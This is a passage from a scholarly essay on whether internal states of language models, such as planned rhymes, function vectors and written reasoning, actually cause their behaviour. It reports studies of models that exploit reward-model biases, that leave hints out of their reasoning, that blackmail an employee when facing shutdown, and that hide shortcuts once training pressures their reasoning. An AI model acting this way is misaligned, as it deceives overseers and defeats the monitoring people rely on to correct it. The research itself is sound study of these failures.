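Williams applies these conditions to output features, such as those involved in the rhyme, and to function vectors. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* identified function vectors by showing models a few examples of a task, such as giving a word's opposite. A small number of attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, carried a compact representation of the task. Researchers compute the function vector by averaging each of these heads' outputs over many examples and adding the averages together. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a different text can make the model perform the task there. Williams and Tim Bayne suggest in *Chatting with Bots* (2024) that function vectors may play part of the role intentions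 play in guiding action.

According to Friedman and Duede, Williams concludes that both kinds of state can meet the abstraction condition and plausibly have a directive function. Both can also be about outcomes at least ten tokens ahead, which modestly meets the condition of distant outcomes.

One objection to giving the "rabbit" features a directive function is that they might be a forecast of how the line will end, which comes true because the model uses it to choose the earlier words. Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, and forecasting the rhyme would help with that. Later training usually scores text that the model produces, so a state that leads to a good rhyme is then useful because it causes the rhyme. If a state's function is the effect that explains why training kept it, the same features could start as forecasts and acquire a directive function later.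 The rhyme experiment can't show whether this happened, because it tests only what the features do now.

The evidence on abstraction is also mixed. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in the right language each time, although the researchers had to activate the new features several times more strongly than usual. By contrast, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that function vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when they came from different formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. A state can therefore make a model perform a task without representing that task in a fully general way.

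Commitment is harder to find. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) follows an older definition of intention as "choice with commitment". *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) describes intentions as storing the result of deliberation, so that someone can decide now and act later. When "rabbit" and "habit" are active together, they look more like options in a deliberation than its result. Williams notes that endings the model doesn't choose still influence how it writes the line, and thinks this is in tension with commitment.

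Friedman and Duede reply that people do something similar when they keep a Plan B. They can be committed to a plan while carrying it out in a way that leaves an attractive alternative open. This is a good reason not to infer a lack of commitment from the influence of "habit". But a person with a Plan B has settled on a Plan A, and the rhyme experiment doesn't show that the model has. Researchers could test this by inserting a word in the middle of the line that makes it difficult to end with "rabbit". If the model usually ended with "rabbit" anyway, that would be evidence of commitment. If it switched to "habit" as soon as that became slightly easier, it had probably preferred "rabbit" without settling on it.

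The model only partly meets the last condition, a place in wider planning. The "rabbit" features lead the model to write a comparison, which is a means of reaching the planned word. But people's intentions also rule out conflicting ones, and Williams finds that the states in language models constrain one another less completely than human intentions do. People also keep track of whether they are succeeding, which the rhyme experiment did not test. Williams concludes that if these states are intentions, they are intentions in a different sense from ours.

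A longer-lasting state in another model comes closer to a standing aim. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model deliberately trained to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One feature for these biases was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only one of 100 when the same text was not formatted as a conversation. Five other features that seemed related were active in 19 to 100 per cent of the conversations and at most 3 per cent of the unformatted texts. According to the model's training data, reward models favoured poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. The model often added such a verse without being directly trained to. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of such a verse from about 48 per cent to 12 per cent.

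The same model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup, another answer that reward models supposedly favoured. Here, its training had directly rewarded adding chocolate to recipes, and most of the influence on the answer bypassed the bias features. That looks more like a habit than the pursuit of a goal. But when the researchers suppressed the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables", so the habit alone was not enough to produce the chocolate answer.

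## Reasoning that a model writes down before it answers

Researchers needed special tools to find the planned rhyme in Claude's activations. Many language models also write out intermediate steps that anyone can read. This chain of thought is a passage of step-by-step reasoning that comes before the answer and can run to thousands of words. If the passage causes the answer, it is an internal cause in plain English, as long as we count the text that the model writes and then reads back as part of the system.

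The written reasoning at least partly causes the answer, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. The model therefore computes its answer from the question and the reasoning together. For example, a model might work out 17 × 24 by writing that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68. If someone changes the 68 to 78 before the model adds the two numbers, it will probably answer 418 instead of 408.

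The reasons a model writes down before it answers may not be the ones that determined its answer, just as Larry could talk about haircuts all the way to Gus's shop and still be going for the cream soda. Suppose a user remarks that the answer is probably B, and the model writes a long argument for B that never mentions the remark. The model might have answered B without the argument. Or the argument may have affected the answer, but the model argued for B rather than C only because of the remark.

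### Cutting the reasoning short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early set of tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had a model with 175 billion parameters reason about multiple-choice questions, usually in three to six sentences. They then cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer at once. The full reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions. Without any reasoning, the model could correctly answer 82 to 96 per cent of the science questions but only 28 per cent of the algebra problems.

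Reasoning can also change answers without making them more accurate. Cutting it short changed the answers to logic questions more than to any others except algebra, yet the full reasoning raised accuracy on the logic questions only from 42 to 43 per cent.

In another test, the researchers inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. One problem said that 30 per cent of a population own a television and that 24 per cent of those own at least four. The right answer is 24 per cent of 30 per cent, or 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the reasoning, the model calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67 per cent. The mistake affected the answer, but the written steps don't explain why the model picked 4.67, since 7.2 is slightly closer to 6.

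Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the text might help for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots, which still gave the model extra computation before it answered, brought no gain in accuracy. Paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, which suggests that the benefit didn't come from a code hidden in the exact wording. So where the reasoning helped, it probably helped because of its content.

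An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. If the question and the reasoning would each have led to B, removing the reasoning doesn't change the answer, even if the model drew on it. Hall's example of two signals that are each strong enough to activate a unit has the same structure. Newer models also correct mistakes in their reasoning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that reasoning models mostly cope with edits to their reasoning, although the edits affect how efficiently they reason. A model that corrects an inserted mistake has used the text, but a test that only compares final answers would not detect this.

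### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can also introduce something that influences a model's answer and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and counted how often models that used a hint acknowledged it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the rates as 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

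Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The answer supposedly came from a Stanford professor in one hint, a stolen answer key in another, and the model's own earlier response in a third. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times.

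The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 per cent, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and changes to the model may explain the difference.

The measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. For the main figures, Young used a language model to classify whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint. A second method first searched for keywords, such as a mention of the professor's opinion, and accepted any match. For the professor hints, the first method gave a rate of 53.9 per cent and the second gave 97.3 per cent. Models therefore seem to mention such a hint nearly every time but often don't present it as the reason for their answer.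 Young's companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), found no acknowledgement in either the reasoning or the final answer in 11.8 per cent of cases.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) investigated how a hint affects a model's answer when the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. They chose 40 questions on which a hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the hinted answer. For each question, they took one piece of reasoning that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then used a form of patching that transfers text instead of activations, pasting the opening sentences of that reasoning after the same question with the hint removed and having the model complete the reasoning 100 times.

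The more sentences the researchers pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rate usually rose gradually rather than jumping at one sentence. The written reasoning was therefore a cause of the answer, even though it left out the hint. The hint had influenced many small choices in the reasoning, such as which facts to recall. It also seems to have made the model less likely to reconsider, since the word "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often in hinted reasoning. A reader would see steps that led to the answer, but not why the model took those steps rather than others.

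### Resampling one sentence at a time

Cutting reasoning short can also give the wrong idea of which sentences matter. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) had a model work on ten difficult mathematics problems, with responses averaging 144 sentences. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and kept only the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning. They then compared the answers with those the model gave when the original sentence stayed in.

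One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was at first heading towards 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. In its thirteenth sentence, the model switched to converting the number to decimal, and its chance of reaching the right answer rose sharply. Forcing an answer at that point would not have revealed this rise, because the model had not yet done the calculation.

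Across the ten problems, sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than calculations. Calculations are necessary, but once the model has a plan, it usually does them anyway.

Macar and colleagues used resampling to test a stated motive. In their scenario, a model facing shutdown can blackmail an employee about his affair. They took 20 pieces of reasoning from each of four models, all ending in blackmail. Some contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". A model can repeat an idea after researchers remove it, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere.

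Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their absence hardly affected what the models did. The effect was equivalent to a shift from about 50 to 53 per cent in a choice between two outcomes. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the sentences about self-preservation look more like rationalisations than causes.

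That conclusion seems right about the sentences but too strong if it also covers the motive. After the researchers removed the sentence, the prompt still contained the threat to the model, and a tendency to avoid shutdown could have affected the plan without being written down. Removing the threat and keeping the opportunity for blackmail would test the motive better.

In the same study, sentences that the researchers wrote or took from another context had little effect on how often models chose blackmail when inserted into their reasoning. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail altogether. Tests that insert text from elsewhere may therefore underestimate how much a model's own reasoning matters.

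### Training that changed the reasoning

Training can also change what a model writes about its behaviour without making the behaviour less common. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. It looked at shortcuts, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended.

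During the run, the model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, measured by how often related terms appeared. But features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common, and the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46.

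During training, the model wrote about shortcuts less while taking them more, so someone who looked only at the reasoning could have wrongly concluded that training was removing whatever caused them. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions, though it comes from only two runs. A change in what a model reports therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a change in what causes its behaviour.

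### How people explain their own behaviour

People also give reasons that leave out what influenced them. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often don't observe the causes of their behaviour but infer them from common ideas about what makes a good reason. Such an inference can be correct, so one mistaken explanation doesn't show that people are always wrong about their reasons. Unlike a model that reasons before it answers, the shoppers explained a choice they had already made, so their explanation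 could not have caused it.

A closer parallel is the explanation a model gives after answering. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested such explanations by planting instructions in models' reasoning to leave out an expected name, such as Einstein. Some instructions included a mild justification, for example that pseudo-scientific groups had misused the name, while others included a declaration of hatred for humans. The planted reasoning influenced the models' answers, but their later explanations didn't mention it.

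### Tasks that a model can't do without writing

Most of the failures so far involve questions that a model might have answered without writing anything. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before producing a token. If a task needs more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that written reasoning is a reliable guide when the model needs it, and that it is a rationalisation only in other cases.

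Some evidence supports this. When Lanham and colleagues gave models addition problems, the reasoning changed the answer more often on harder problems and less often in larger models. On seven of their eight original tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of one with 175 billion. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) identifies only two earlier sets of experiments in which the model demonstrably needed its reasoning, one of them by Emmons and colleagues. In both, the reasoning almost perfectly revealed what researchers were looking for.

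Bürger and colleagues found cases where a model's written reasoning didn't acknowledge a detail that influenced its answer. They gave models hard diagnosis problems and examined those that the models had less than a 1 per cent chance of answering correctly without reasoning. They then compared how often a model was right with and without a detail such as the patient's sex. For example, if a model is right in 50 of 100 runs with the detail and 40 of 100 without it, the detail must have contributed to at least 10 of the 50 correct answers. By this method, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of correct answers, and a clinical detail at least 24 per cent. The models' reasoning almost never acknowledged either influence.

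A patient's sex can be a good reason for a diagnosis, so the models had no obvious need to hide it. Bürger and colleagues suggest how such an influence could bypass the text. A model may need written reasoning to convert laboratory values into familiar units, for instance, but not to take the patient's age into account, which it may do within a single run. A factor might also bias many steps slightly, as the hints did.

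A model's written reasoning is probably more revealing about a factor that takes many consecutive steps to process, though even then the model might write about something else. It is therefore better evidence of the steps in a long calculation than of an influence the model can absorb in one step. For example, a model working out 17 × 24 might write down 17 × 4 = 68. If its answer changes when someone edits the 68, then the 68 helped produce the answer, whatever else influenced it.

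The argument also depends on how much a model can do before it has to write. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch story reporting that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth" to reason outside the usual written sequence. A model that can reuse its layers several times before producing a token can carry out more steps internally, so it may write down fewer of them, even on a hard task.

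## What must be shown before a representation is said to drive behaviour

If someone changes one number in a model's written calculation and the answer changes to match, the number probably mattered. Similar experiments on a network's activations are easier to misread, because researchers have to decide which pattern of activity to change and may change more than they intended. They usually want to prove that a representation *R*, formed when the system runs normally, affects a behaviour *B* because of what *R* represents.

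Each part of this claim can fail without the others. A state might exist only because an experimenter put it there, or it might occur naturally but have no effect. It might also have an effect unrelated to its content, just as a soprano's high note can shatter a glass whatever her words mean.

### Two formulas for an effect

The effect of setting *R* to one value rather than another is

E[*B* | do(*R* = *r*₁)] − E[*B* | do(*R* = *r*₀)].

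*B* is the behaviour expressed as a number, such as 1 if a model outputs "Sacramento" and 0 if it outputs anything else. *R* is the internal state, and *r*₁ and *r*₀ are two values it could take. E stands for the average over many runs, and the vertical bar means "given that". do(*R* = *r*₁) means someone sets *R* to *r*₁, regardless of the value the input would have produced. Without the "do", the formula would measure only a correlation, because it would compare runs in which *R* happened to have each value.

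A tiny network in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows the difference between a value that only correlates with the output and one that affects it. The network takes a number *x*, computes three hidden values (*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃) = (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which always equals *x*. Suppose *x* is 1 in half of the runs and 5 in the other half. Then *h*₁ equals the output in every run, so the two are perfectly correlated. But if we set *h*₁ ourselves, the average output is 3 whichever value we choose, because the output doesn't use *h*₁. Setting *h*₃ to 5 instead of 1 raises the output by 4.

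Setting *h*₂ to 2 instead of 0 also raises the output by 4. Yet *h*₂ is 0 in every ordinary run, so it can't explain why the network gives different outputs for different inputs. To rule out such cases, we need the part of the input's effect that passes through *R*:

E[*B* | do(*X* = *x*₀, *R* = *R*(*x*₁))] − E[*B* | do(*X* = *x*₀)].

Here *X* is the input, *x*₀ and *x*₁ are two possible inputs, and *R*(*x*₁) is the value *R* would have if the input were *x*₁. The first term keeps the input at *x*₀ but sets *R* to *R*(*x*₁), as patching does. With inputs of 1 and 5, the effect through *h*₃ is 4, and the effects through *h*₁ and *h*₂ are zero. In the Dallas example, *x*₀ is the prompt about Dallas, *x*₁ is the one about Oakland, and *R* is the group of features for the state. Giving those features their Oakland values while the prompt still names Dallas changes *B* from 0 to 1.

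The effects that the second formula assigns to different routes need not add up to the total effect. Suppose the threshold unit with weights of 0.6 receives one signal through *R* and another through a shortcut, and both signals copy the input. With a bias of −1, the unit fires only when both signals are 1. Changing the input from 0 to 1 makes it fire, but changing only *R* doesn't, so the effect through *R* is zero even though the unit can't fire without it. With a bias of −0.5, either signal alone makes the unit fire, so the effect through each route equals the total effect.

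### A patch that looks perfect

Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network to show that a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. Researchers often patch along a direction that combines several hidden values. For example, patching along the direction (1, 1, 0) changes *h*₁ and *h*₂ by the same amount and leaves *h*₃ unchanged.

If **v** is that direction scaled to a length of 1, the patched state is

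**h**(patched) = **h**(target) + (*p*(source) − *p*(target)) **v**,

where *p* measures how far each run's hidden state extends along **v**. The source run has an input of 5 and a hidden state of (5, 0, 5). The target run has an input of 1 and a hidden state of (1, 0, 1). To match the source along this direction, the sum of *h*₁ and *h*₂ has to rise from 1 to 5, so the patch adds 2 to each. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

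The patch makes the network behave as though its input were 5, by using the variation in *h*₁ to push *h*₂ to a value it never otherwise has. The direction passes both formulas even though *h*₁ never affects the output and *h*₂ never varies in normal running. If we replace *h*₁ and *h*₂ completely with their values from the source run, we get (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model released in 2019. They gave it unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. If Mary and John go to a shop and John hands some milk to someone, the missing last word should be "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model uses information about which name came first, and that one layer of neurons contributes little to the task. The researchers searched that layer for a direction that would reverse this information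 when patched.

Patching along the direction the researchers found reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent on average, while patching the whole layer slightly increased it. The layer has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers, so changes along at least three-quarters of its independent directions have no effect on later computation. When the researchers removed the part of their direction that has no such effect, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. By contrast, a direction they found in the main stream of activations, to which every layer adds its output, kept most of its effect after the same test.

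They also found misleading directions after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so these directions can appear even in a layer that has learned nothing about names. A similar mechanism may explain why, as Hase and colleagues found, editing a layer can change a fact that tracing had not located there. The edit may open a route through the layer that the model doesn't normally use.

### Whether the patch is an illusion

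Makelov and colleagues call such a result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think the results reflect how networks distribute information over many units. Several of them had developed the method that Makelov and colleagues used to find directions.

Their main argument applies the test for illusions to *h*₃, which everyone agrees carries the signal in the tiny network. The test removes the part of a direction that has no effect on the output, then patches along the rest. For *h*₃, the rest is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. So by this test, the most obviously correct direction also counts as an illusion.

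The same calculation for (1, 1, 0) gives 2.6, so the misleading direction does better than the correct one. If we first rescale what is left to a length of 1, both directions give 5. Either way, the test doesn't show which direction is correct here, because a single output can respond to only one direction. This is a good objection to relying on the test in the tiny network, but it applies less clearly to a layer that passes on 768 numbers.

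Wu and colleagues also compare the network to the sum *x* − *x* + *x*, which we can read as copying the input in two different ways. Perhaps the layer in GPT-2 likewise contains two signals about the names that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible and that they have no general definition of the true explanation. They add that rotating the axes of their tiny network would make the misleading direction look like the correct one. But they think real networks are unlikely to contain many strong signals that cancel almost exactly, especially since such directions appear even with random weights.

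The two groups also disagree about how large the effect in GPT-2 was. Patching along the direction in the layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which Wu and colleagues treat as a failure to find anything. They point out that a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50 per cent, though the answer would stay the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component can matter even if it cannot change the answer alone.

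No input to the tiny network can produce the state (3, 2, 1), which matters more than the label for the claim about how the network ordinarily runs. The patch shows what the network would do in that state, not what it does when it processes a 5. The sum of *h*₁ and *h*₂ is 5 in many ordinary runs, so researchers would not have found the problem by checking that the patched quantity has a normal value. They have to check the whole state that the patch creates.

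How researchers choose a direction also matters. In GPT-2, they searched for one that changed the output, so the change was weak evidence that the model normally used that direction. The probes for Othello-GPT were trained only to read the board, so it was stronger evidence when the edits changed the model's moves as predicted. Researchers can still choose a direction by its effect if they then test it on new cases. Wu and colleagues criticise Makelov and colleagues for finding a direction from a single pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. A direction that turns "Paris" into "Rome" for that pair may only make the model repeat the answer to the other prompt.

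### When other parts take over

Interventions can also make a state look unimportant when it isn't. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's methods, describes cases in which researchers remove part of a network and other parts compensate. Researchers call this the hydra effect.

Removing a state can leave the output unchanged even if that state had been supplying all of it. Suppose a state *R* copies the input *x*, and a backup unit *K* supplies whatever *R* is missing, so that *K* is *x* − *R*, or zero if that is negative. The output is *R* + *K*. With an input of 5, *R* is 5, *K* is 0 and the output is 5. If we set *R* to zero, *K* rises to 5 and the output stays at 5. Someone who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that *R* had contributed nothing before it was removed.

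Setting a representation *R* to zero may leave the output unchanged if a backup component *K* compensates. One remedy is to hold *K* at its original value of 0 while setting *R* to zero, which makes the output fall to 0. Raising *R* instead of removing it also works here, since an *R* of 8 gives an output of 8. Removing a state and raising it can therefore give different results, and a failed removal is weaker evidence against a cause than a successful change is evidence for one.

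Sometimes two redundant routes are both active all along and either is enough, so neither is a backup. Removing one doesn't change the behaviour, as with the two signals in Hall's example. Removing both shows that they matter together, but not how much the model relied on each.

### Activity outside its normal range

Holding a backup at zero while removing the state it backs up creates a combination that the network would never produce on its own. Many interventions have a similar effect, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens.

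Suppose a network's states, plotted by the activations of two neurons, always fall within a circle of radius 5 around zero. One run has the state (5, 0) and another has (0, 5). Patching the first neuron's activation from the first run into the second gives (5, 5), which lies outside the circle, about 7.1 from the centre, even though each activation is normal on its own. Grant and colleagues prove that patching single activations can produce abnormal states like this for almost any arrangement of normal states, unless the states fill a box whose sides are parallel to the neurons' axes.

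They then examined three common ways of intervening on real models, and all three moved activations further from the normal pattern than natural variation would explain. They also note that some of Lindsey and colleagues' experiments multiplied feature values by as much as 15.

Unusual activity doesn't always spoil an experiment. In the tiny network, we could set *h*₁ to 100 without affecting the output, since nothing later uses it. Grant and colleagues call such changes harmless, but only for certain claims. A change that doesn't affect the output could still mislead someone who wants to know what an intermediate layer does.

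The harmful cases activate routes that the network doesn't normally use. The behaviour may then match the researchers' prediction for the wrong reason, as it does with (3, 2, 1), or the intervention may change some other behaviour that the researchers never test. To reduce this problem, Grant and colleagues added a penalty for unusual activations to the search for a direction. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty kept the patched states closer to normal without making the patches less accurate.

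Some edits to Othello-GPT's activations represented boards that no legal game could reach. Such boards make unusual activations more likely, so the edits might have changed the model's moves by disturbing its processing in some other way. The risk is probably small, because a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce exactly the moves that the edited board allows. Still, comparing the edited activations with those from ordinary games would strengthen the evidence.

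### Matching a network to an algorithm

The tests so far each concern a single state, but researchers often want to show that a network carries out a procedure with several steps. They can do so through causal abstraction, which *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes as mapping a network to a simpler algorithm. Each variable in the algorithm corresponds to some part of the network's activity, and changing the variable must have the same effect as changing that activity.

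Suppose we think a network adds three numbers by first computing *S* = *a* + *b* and then adding *c*. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, *S* is 3 and the answer is 6. For 4, 5 and 6, *S* is 9. If we keep the first set of inputs but replace *S* with 9, the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12. We then run the network on the first set of inputs, but replace the activations we think represent *S* with those from the second set. If the network also outputs 12, it passes the test. The share of these tests it passes is its interchange-intervention accuracy. Wu and colleagues report scores of around 85 per cent for the language model Alpaca on a simple reasoning task, even in unfamiliar kinds of test.

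More than one explanation of a network can get a perfect score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. With two hidden layers of three units each, it was small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation of the kinds they were considering. They tested just two algorithms, and each matched the network perfectly in several places.

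Two algorithms can compute XOR by checking different facts about the inputs. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then answers yes only if the first check succeeds and the second fails. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then answers yes if either check succeeds. When both inputs are 1, both of the first algorithm's checks succeed and both of the second's fail. If a network matches both algorithms perfectly, the match can't show which of these facts the network represents.

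Méloux and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, starting with parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own. They found many such parts and more than one valid interpretation of each. These competing explanations assign different contents to a state, so an explanation that lets us predict and control the network may be enough for an engineer, but it doesn't show that the state affects behaviour because of what it represents. XOR has only four possible inputs, so few tests could separate the explanations. A richer task allows more tests, though a larger network also contains more places where a false match could occur.

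A further problem is that almost any network matches any algorithm if the mapping between them can be as complicated as we like. Sutter and colleagues prove this by assuming, among other things, that the hidden layers keep different inputs distinct and can still lead to every possible output. On the task with Mary and John, they also found mappings with 100 per cent accuracy for language models that had random weights and could not do the task at all.

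This is possible because the mapping itself can perform the computation attributed to the network. In the addition example, a complicated mapping could read *a*, *b* and *c* from the activations, compute *a* + *b*, replace the sum with a new value, and then produce whatever activations make the network output the required answer. This could work even if the network never computed the sum. A nonlinear probe for black and white discs raised a milder version of the same worry, because the probe itself could convert "mine" and "yours" into colours.

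Most researchers therefore allow only linear mappings, which rotate or stretch the activations. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), there was no known pretrained large language model with a causal variable that only a nonlinear mapping could reveal. But small recurrent networks that repeat sequences have such variables, so allowing only linear mappings can hide real structure. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They found that simpler mappings were enough for a perfect score as training progressed, which suggests that researchers should report how complicated a mapping is along with how well it works.

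A network with random weights is also a useful control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard methods found brain activity that seemed to track the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for running so many tests. The paper gives a similar example from AI, in which a probe used the activations of a language model with random weights to predict, better than chance, whether film reviews were positive or negative. A method that finds a mechanism in a trained network should therefore find much less in an untrained copy.

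### Eight requirements

Each of these mistakes suggests something that researchers should check. Together with the claim itself, they lead to eight requirements:

1. In ordinary runs, the state varies with what it supposedly represents. In the tiny network, *h*₂ fails because it never changes.
2. Changing the state changes the behaviour in the way its content predicts. *h*₁ fails because the output doesn't use it.
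3. Removing the state matters, at least when researchers prevent other parts from taking over.
4. The effects are specific. Changing a representation of Texas should change answers that depend on the state, and leave unrelated answers alone.
5. The intervention keeps the whole pattern of activity within its normal range.
6. Researchers can trace the route from the input to the state and from the state to the behaviour, and that route is active in ordinary runs.
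7. The result holds in new contexts, including cases that played no part in choosing the state or the mapping.
8. When the state is wrong, the behaviour is wrong in the same way.

The last requirement comes from the idea, which Harding also defends, that a representation must be able to misrepresent. Suppose a draught cools a thermostat's strip while the rest of the room stays warm. The strip bends as it would in a cold room, and the furnace comes on. The furnace responds to the strip, not directly to the room. Errors in a network can separate a representation from what it represents in the same way, without any intervention. But they don't prove that the representation drives the behaviour, because a confusing input could separately cause an error in the state and a similar error in the behaviour.

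Some requirements matter more than others. A state that never varies can't explain differences in ordinary behaviour, and a state that makes no difference under any intervention is not a cause. But a state can be a cause even if nobody has traced how it affects behaviour, or if a backup mechanism hides the effect of removing it. The requirements can also conflict, since blocking the backup may push activity out of its normal range. Researchers then have to combine imperfect experiments that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

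The list also does not settle what gives a state its content. It tests whether behaviour follows the content researchers assign, so a network that had the same weights as a trained one by accident would also pass. Anyone who thinks, as Dretske did, that content also depends on history needs evidence about training.

### How the cases compare

In the table below, "partly" means the evidence is mixed or covers only some cases. A dash means nobody intervened on the state.

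| State and behaviour | Varies with content | Predicted change | Removal matters | Specific | In range | Route traced | New contexts | Matching errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bend in a thermostat's strip; furnace | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden units in the network of sixteen facts; true or false | Yes | Untested | Only as a group | Untested | – | Untested | Partly | Untested |
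| Hidden nodes in simulated creatures; movement | Content unknown | Content unknown | Untested | Untested | No | Yes | Untested | Untested |
| Brain activity before self-timed movements; movement | Partly | Untested | Untested | Untested | – | Untested | Partly | Untested |
| Othello-GPT's board; next move | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Planned rhyme; second line | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Partly | Partly | Untested |
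| Written steps of reasoning; answer | Partly | Partly | Depends on the task | Untested | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

The thermostat meets every requirement because people designed it to be simple and can inspect every part. Meeting the requirements therefore shows only that a state with a certain content affects what the system does, not that the system has a mind or acts for reasons.

A complete record of a system isn't enough to show that a representation drives its behaviour. Juel and colleagues could trace every cause in their simulated creatures, but they measured how much the hidden nodes contributed without establishing what each one represented. Their calculation also weights all states equally, including some that a creature might never be in, so the table has a "no" under range. Szeider's agents without a task have no row because that study didn't record their activations.

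Of the trained-network states discussed here, Othello-GPT's representation of the board has the best evidence that it drives behaviour. That evidence is weakest on natural errors, because late in the game the model can often find legal moves even where the probe misreads the board. Researchers could look for positions where the probe reads one disc as the wrong colour and check whether the model favours a move that would be legal only if the disc were that colour. If it favoured that move more often than when the probe read the disc correctly, this would support the claim without editing the model's internal states.

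The planned rhyme passes the test of predicted change, but inserting a word that doesn't fit the rhyme scheme may put the model in an unusual state. Swapping "rabbit" for "habit" would be a gentler test, because both were already active at the line break. Researchers could gradually strengthen the "habit" feature and see whether the ending changes while the feature's activation is still within the range found in other poems. They could also look for poems in which the model's features represent a planned word that doesn't rhyme, and check whether the line then fails to rhyme.

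The problem with range also affects written reasoning, because the sentences that Macar and colleagues inserted from elsewhere could be readable but unlike anything the model would have written at that point.

### Control and complete explanation

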